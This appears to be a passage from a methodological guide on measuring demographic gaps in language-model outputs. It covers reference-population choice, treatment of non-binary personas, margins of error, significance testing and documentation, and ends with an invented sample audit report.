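Official statistics often record only two sexes, but models also write non-binary characters. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and had them invent a person to fit each one. GPT-4o's personas were 25.7% women, 44.8% men, 29.2% non-binary and 0.4% other. It placed most of them in large US cities, so one possible reference population is US residents, 50.5% of whom are women.

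| Treatment of non-binary and other personas | Women's share | Gap from US residents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total | 25.7% | −24.8 points |
| Drop them | 36.5% | −14.0 points |
| Split them evenly between women and men | 40.5% | −10.0 points |
| Count them all as women | 55.3% | +4.8 points |

The last row is an extreme case that few people would defend, but it shows that the choice could reverse the gap. Keeping everyone in the total shows how many women a user would see. Dropping the non-binary personas compares women only with men, which suits a two-sex reference but hides that GPT-4o made nearly a third of its personas non-binary. Evaluators should therefore report the non-binary share separately whichever treatment they choose. The choice hardly matters for GPT-3.5, because only 0.1% of its personas were non-binary.

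Dropping a category can also make a model look more balanced when it is writing fewer women. Amidei and colleagues altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. GPT-4o then made 89% of its personas non-binary, and the share who were women fell from 25.7% to 4.7%. But counting only women and men, the share of women rose from 36.5% to 42.7%. An evaluator who dropped the non-binary personas would report progress towards an even split and miss what may be a harmful stereotype.

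GPT-4o produced the questionnaire answers in an earlier study, while simulating a group of 655 women and 171 men. That group is another possible reference. If the question is whether the personas match it, the reference is 79.3% women, and the gap is negative in every row of the table.

The evaluator also has to apply the same rule for race to both the outputs and the reference figures. As the earlier persona audit showed, a White deficit can come partly from official figures that count Hispanic people as White too. Some groups have no official figure. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), an audit of model-written stories, takes most of its reference from the US census but uses a dataset drawn from Wikipedia for people of Middle Eastern and North African origin. The gap for that group is therefore measured against a different population from the one used for everyone else.

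### Error on both sides of the gap

Even with perfect labels, the output share is an estimate. For *n* independent outputs:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ n)

For 1,000 stories and a share of 40%, this gives the 3-point margin mentioned earlier, or a 95% interval of about 37% to 43%. If the evaluator used ten prompt wordings and wants the result to hold for other wordings, the margin should reflect how much the results vary across the ten. Suppose each wording produced 100 stories, and the ten shares of women have a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin for their average is then about 7 points.

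The reference has its own error if it comes from a survey. The two margins combine as follows:

margin of the gap = √(output margin² + reference margin²)

If the two shares have margins of error of 3 and 2 points, the gap between them has a margin of 3.6 points. This margin doesn't cover mistakes in how the source classified people. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes a study in which existing datasets had misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. The margin also leaves out error from the reference's age. If women's share of a job rises by half a point a year, a six-year-old reference is 3 points too low.

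Evaluators often test whether a gap is statistically significant. The p-value is the probability that a model matching the reference exactly would produce a gap at least this large by chance, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Suppose the reference is 20% and the model's share is 21%:

| Outputs | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | below 0.001 |

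The gap is 1 point in every row. Hardly any model will match a reference exactly, so with enough outputs the difference from almost every reference will be statistically significant. The size of the gap and its margin of error are more useful than the significance test because they show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini made 2% of people with men's names Buddhist, against a reference of about 1%, and the difference was significant with 500 profiles. The share was also 2% for people with names typical of baby boomers, but with 50 profiles the difference from the same reference was not significant. The paper's overall "deviation bias" score is the proportion of comparisons that are significant, so generating more profiles would tend to raise a model's score even if its behaviour stayed the same. The paper also reports the size of each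 difference and an interval for each share, which don't have this problem.

### How wrong the reference would have to be

If women make up 40% of the developers in a model's outputs but 20% in the workforce data, survey error can't plausibly explain the gap, because the workforce figure would have to double to close it. But if women make up 45% of the doctors in the outputs, that share is 1 point below one of the US figures mentioned earlier and 1.4 points above the other. The evaluator should then report that the model's share is close to the real one, without claiming that it overrepresents or underrepresents women.

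The same check works for labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) counts how many labels would have to change to erase a difference between two sets of model answers. Out of 600 labels, one difference needed seven changes and another needed 50. For the 1,000 developer stories, the gap from training text with 30% women would disappear if 100 of the 400 developers labelled as women were really men. The evaluator can compare that number with the error rate from the hand-checked stories.

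### Documenting where the reference came from

Wang and colleagues compared their profiles with US figures on politics, religion, sexual orientation and social class for each gender, race and generation. No single survey covers all of these, so they combined figures dated 2018 to 2025 from several organisations, including the Pew Research Center, Gallup and Ipsos.

Their source for political data measures party affiliation, but they asked in the prompt whether the person was liberal, neutral or conservative. Many people who belong to no party still have liberal or conservative views. This mismatch can't explain the main result, since GPT-4o mini made nearly everyone liberal, but it could matter for a model with a more realistic mix.

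The paper's tables give the size of each difference as Cohen's h, without the reference share beside it:

h = 2 × arcsin(√output share) − 2 × arcsin(√reference share)

A reader can calculate the reference share from h and the model's share. GPT-4o mini made 100% of people with women's names liberal. The main table gives an h of 1.79, which implies a reference of 39%. The supplement gives 2.07 for the same result, which implies 26%, the same reference as for men. The gap is therefore either 61 or 74 points. Printing the reference share in each row would have made the inconsistency easy to spot.

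Studies also need a rule for counting comparisons that have no reference. The researchers had no figures on the sexual orientation of Generation Alpha, the youngest group. Of the 24 comparisons for GPT-4o mini when the prompt gave only a name, 22 had a reference, and all 22 were significant. The score is 0.917 (22 out of 24) in the table but 1 (22 out of 22) in the text.

The evaluator should also document how the prompts signalled each group. The names used to signal White people came from a list of New York City baby names and were chosen because few babies of other races had them. GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with these names Jewish, but when the prompt simply described people as White, it made none of them Jewish. Some of the names may have been typical of Jewish families in New York, in which case White Americans as a whole were the wrong reference population for them.

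Rules for cleaning up answers can change the measured gap. Wang and colleagues counted "upper-middle-class" as upper-class, which raises the upper-class share. They state this rule, so a reader who disagrees can recount the answers.

### Choosing the reference before seeing the results

An evaluator who picks the reference after seeing the outputs can choose the direction of the gap without readers knowing.

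Repeated testing creates a similar problem. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for everyday decisions that a model made differently when playing people from different groups. If a scenario showed no significant difference, they could replace it up to three times. With four independent tries at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. They kept 506 cases and state that these came from a deliberate search and don't estimate how common such bias is.

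Setting selection criteria in advance helps, but the criteria can still favour one result. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) used published research to build a real-world comparison for their simulated people. They found 131 studies and kept the 47 that met criteria they had set beforehand. One criterion excluded studies without evidence that groups behave differently. If this removed studies that had looked for a difference and found none, the reference would exaggerate the real differences between groups.

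An evaluator should write down the question, the main reference population and the exclusion rules before generating any outputs. They can add another reference population later, as long as they say so in the report.

### A sample report

Here is how an evaluator could report an invented audit of stories about software developers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model make developers women as often as women hold the job in the United States? |
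| Reference population | People employed as software developers in the United States |
| Source and year | National labour force survey, 2025: 20% women, margin of 2 points |
| Prompts | Five wordings, 220 requests each, weighted equally, default settings |
| Labels | Gender from pronouns; a hand check of 100 women and 100 men found one error in each group |
| Exclusions | 20 refusals, 60 characters of unstated gender, 20 non-binary characters |
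| Result | 400 women among the other 1,000 characters; 40% after correction for labelling error, interval 36% to 43% |
| Effect of exclusions | 36% of all 1,100 requests if every refusal and unstated character counts as a man, 44% if each counts as a woman |
| Sensitivity | The main gap changes sign only if women are more than 40% of US developers |

The evaluator chose the workforce and equal shares in advance, and added the training text after seeing the results.

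| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap and interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce, 2025 | 20% | +20 points (16 to 24) | The model's developers are women about twice as often as real ones |
| Equal shares | 50% | −10 points (−14 to −7) | The model falls short of an even split, if that is the goal |
| Comparable training text | 30% (margin of 2 points) | +10 points (6 to 14) | The model writes more women than the text it learned from |

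The summary should put the reference in the same sentence as the result: "Women were 40% of the model's software developers, compared with 20% of US software developers in 2025."
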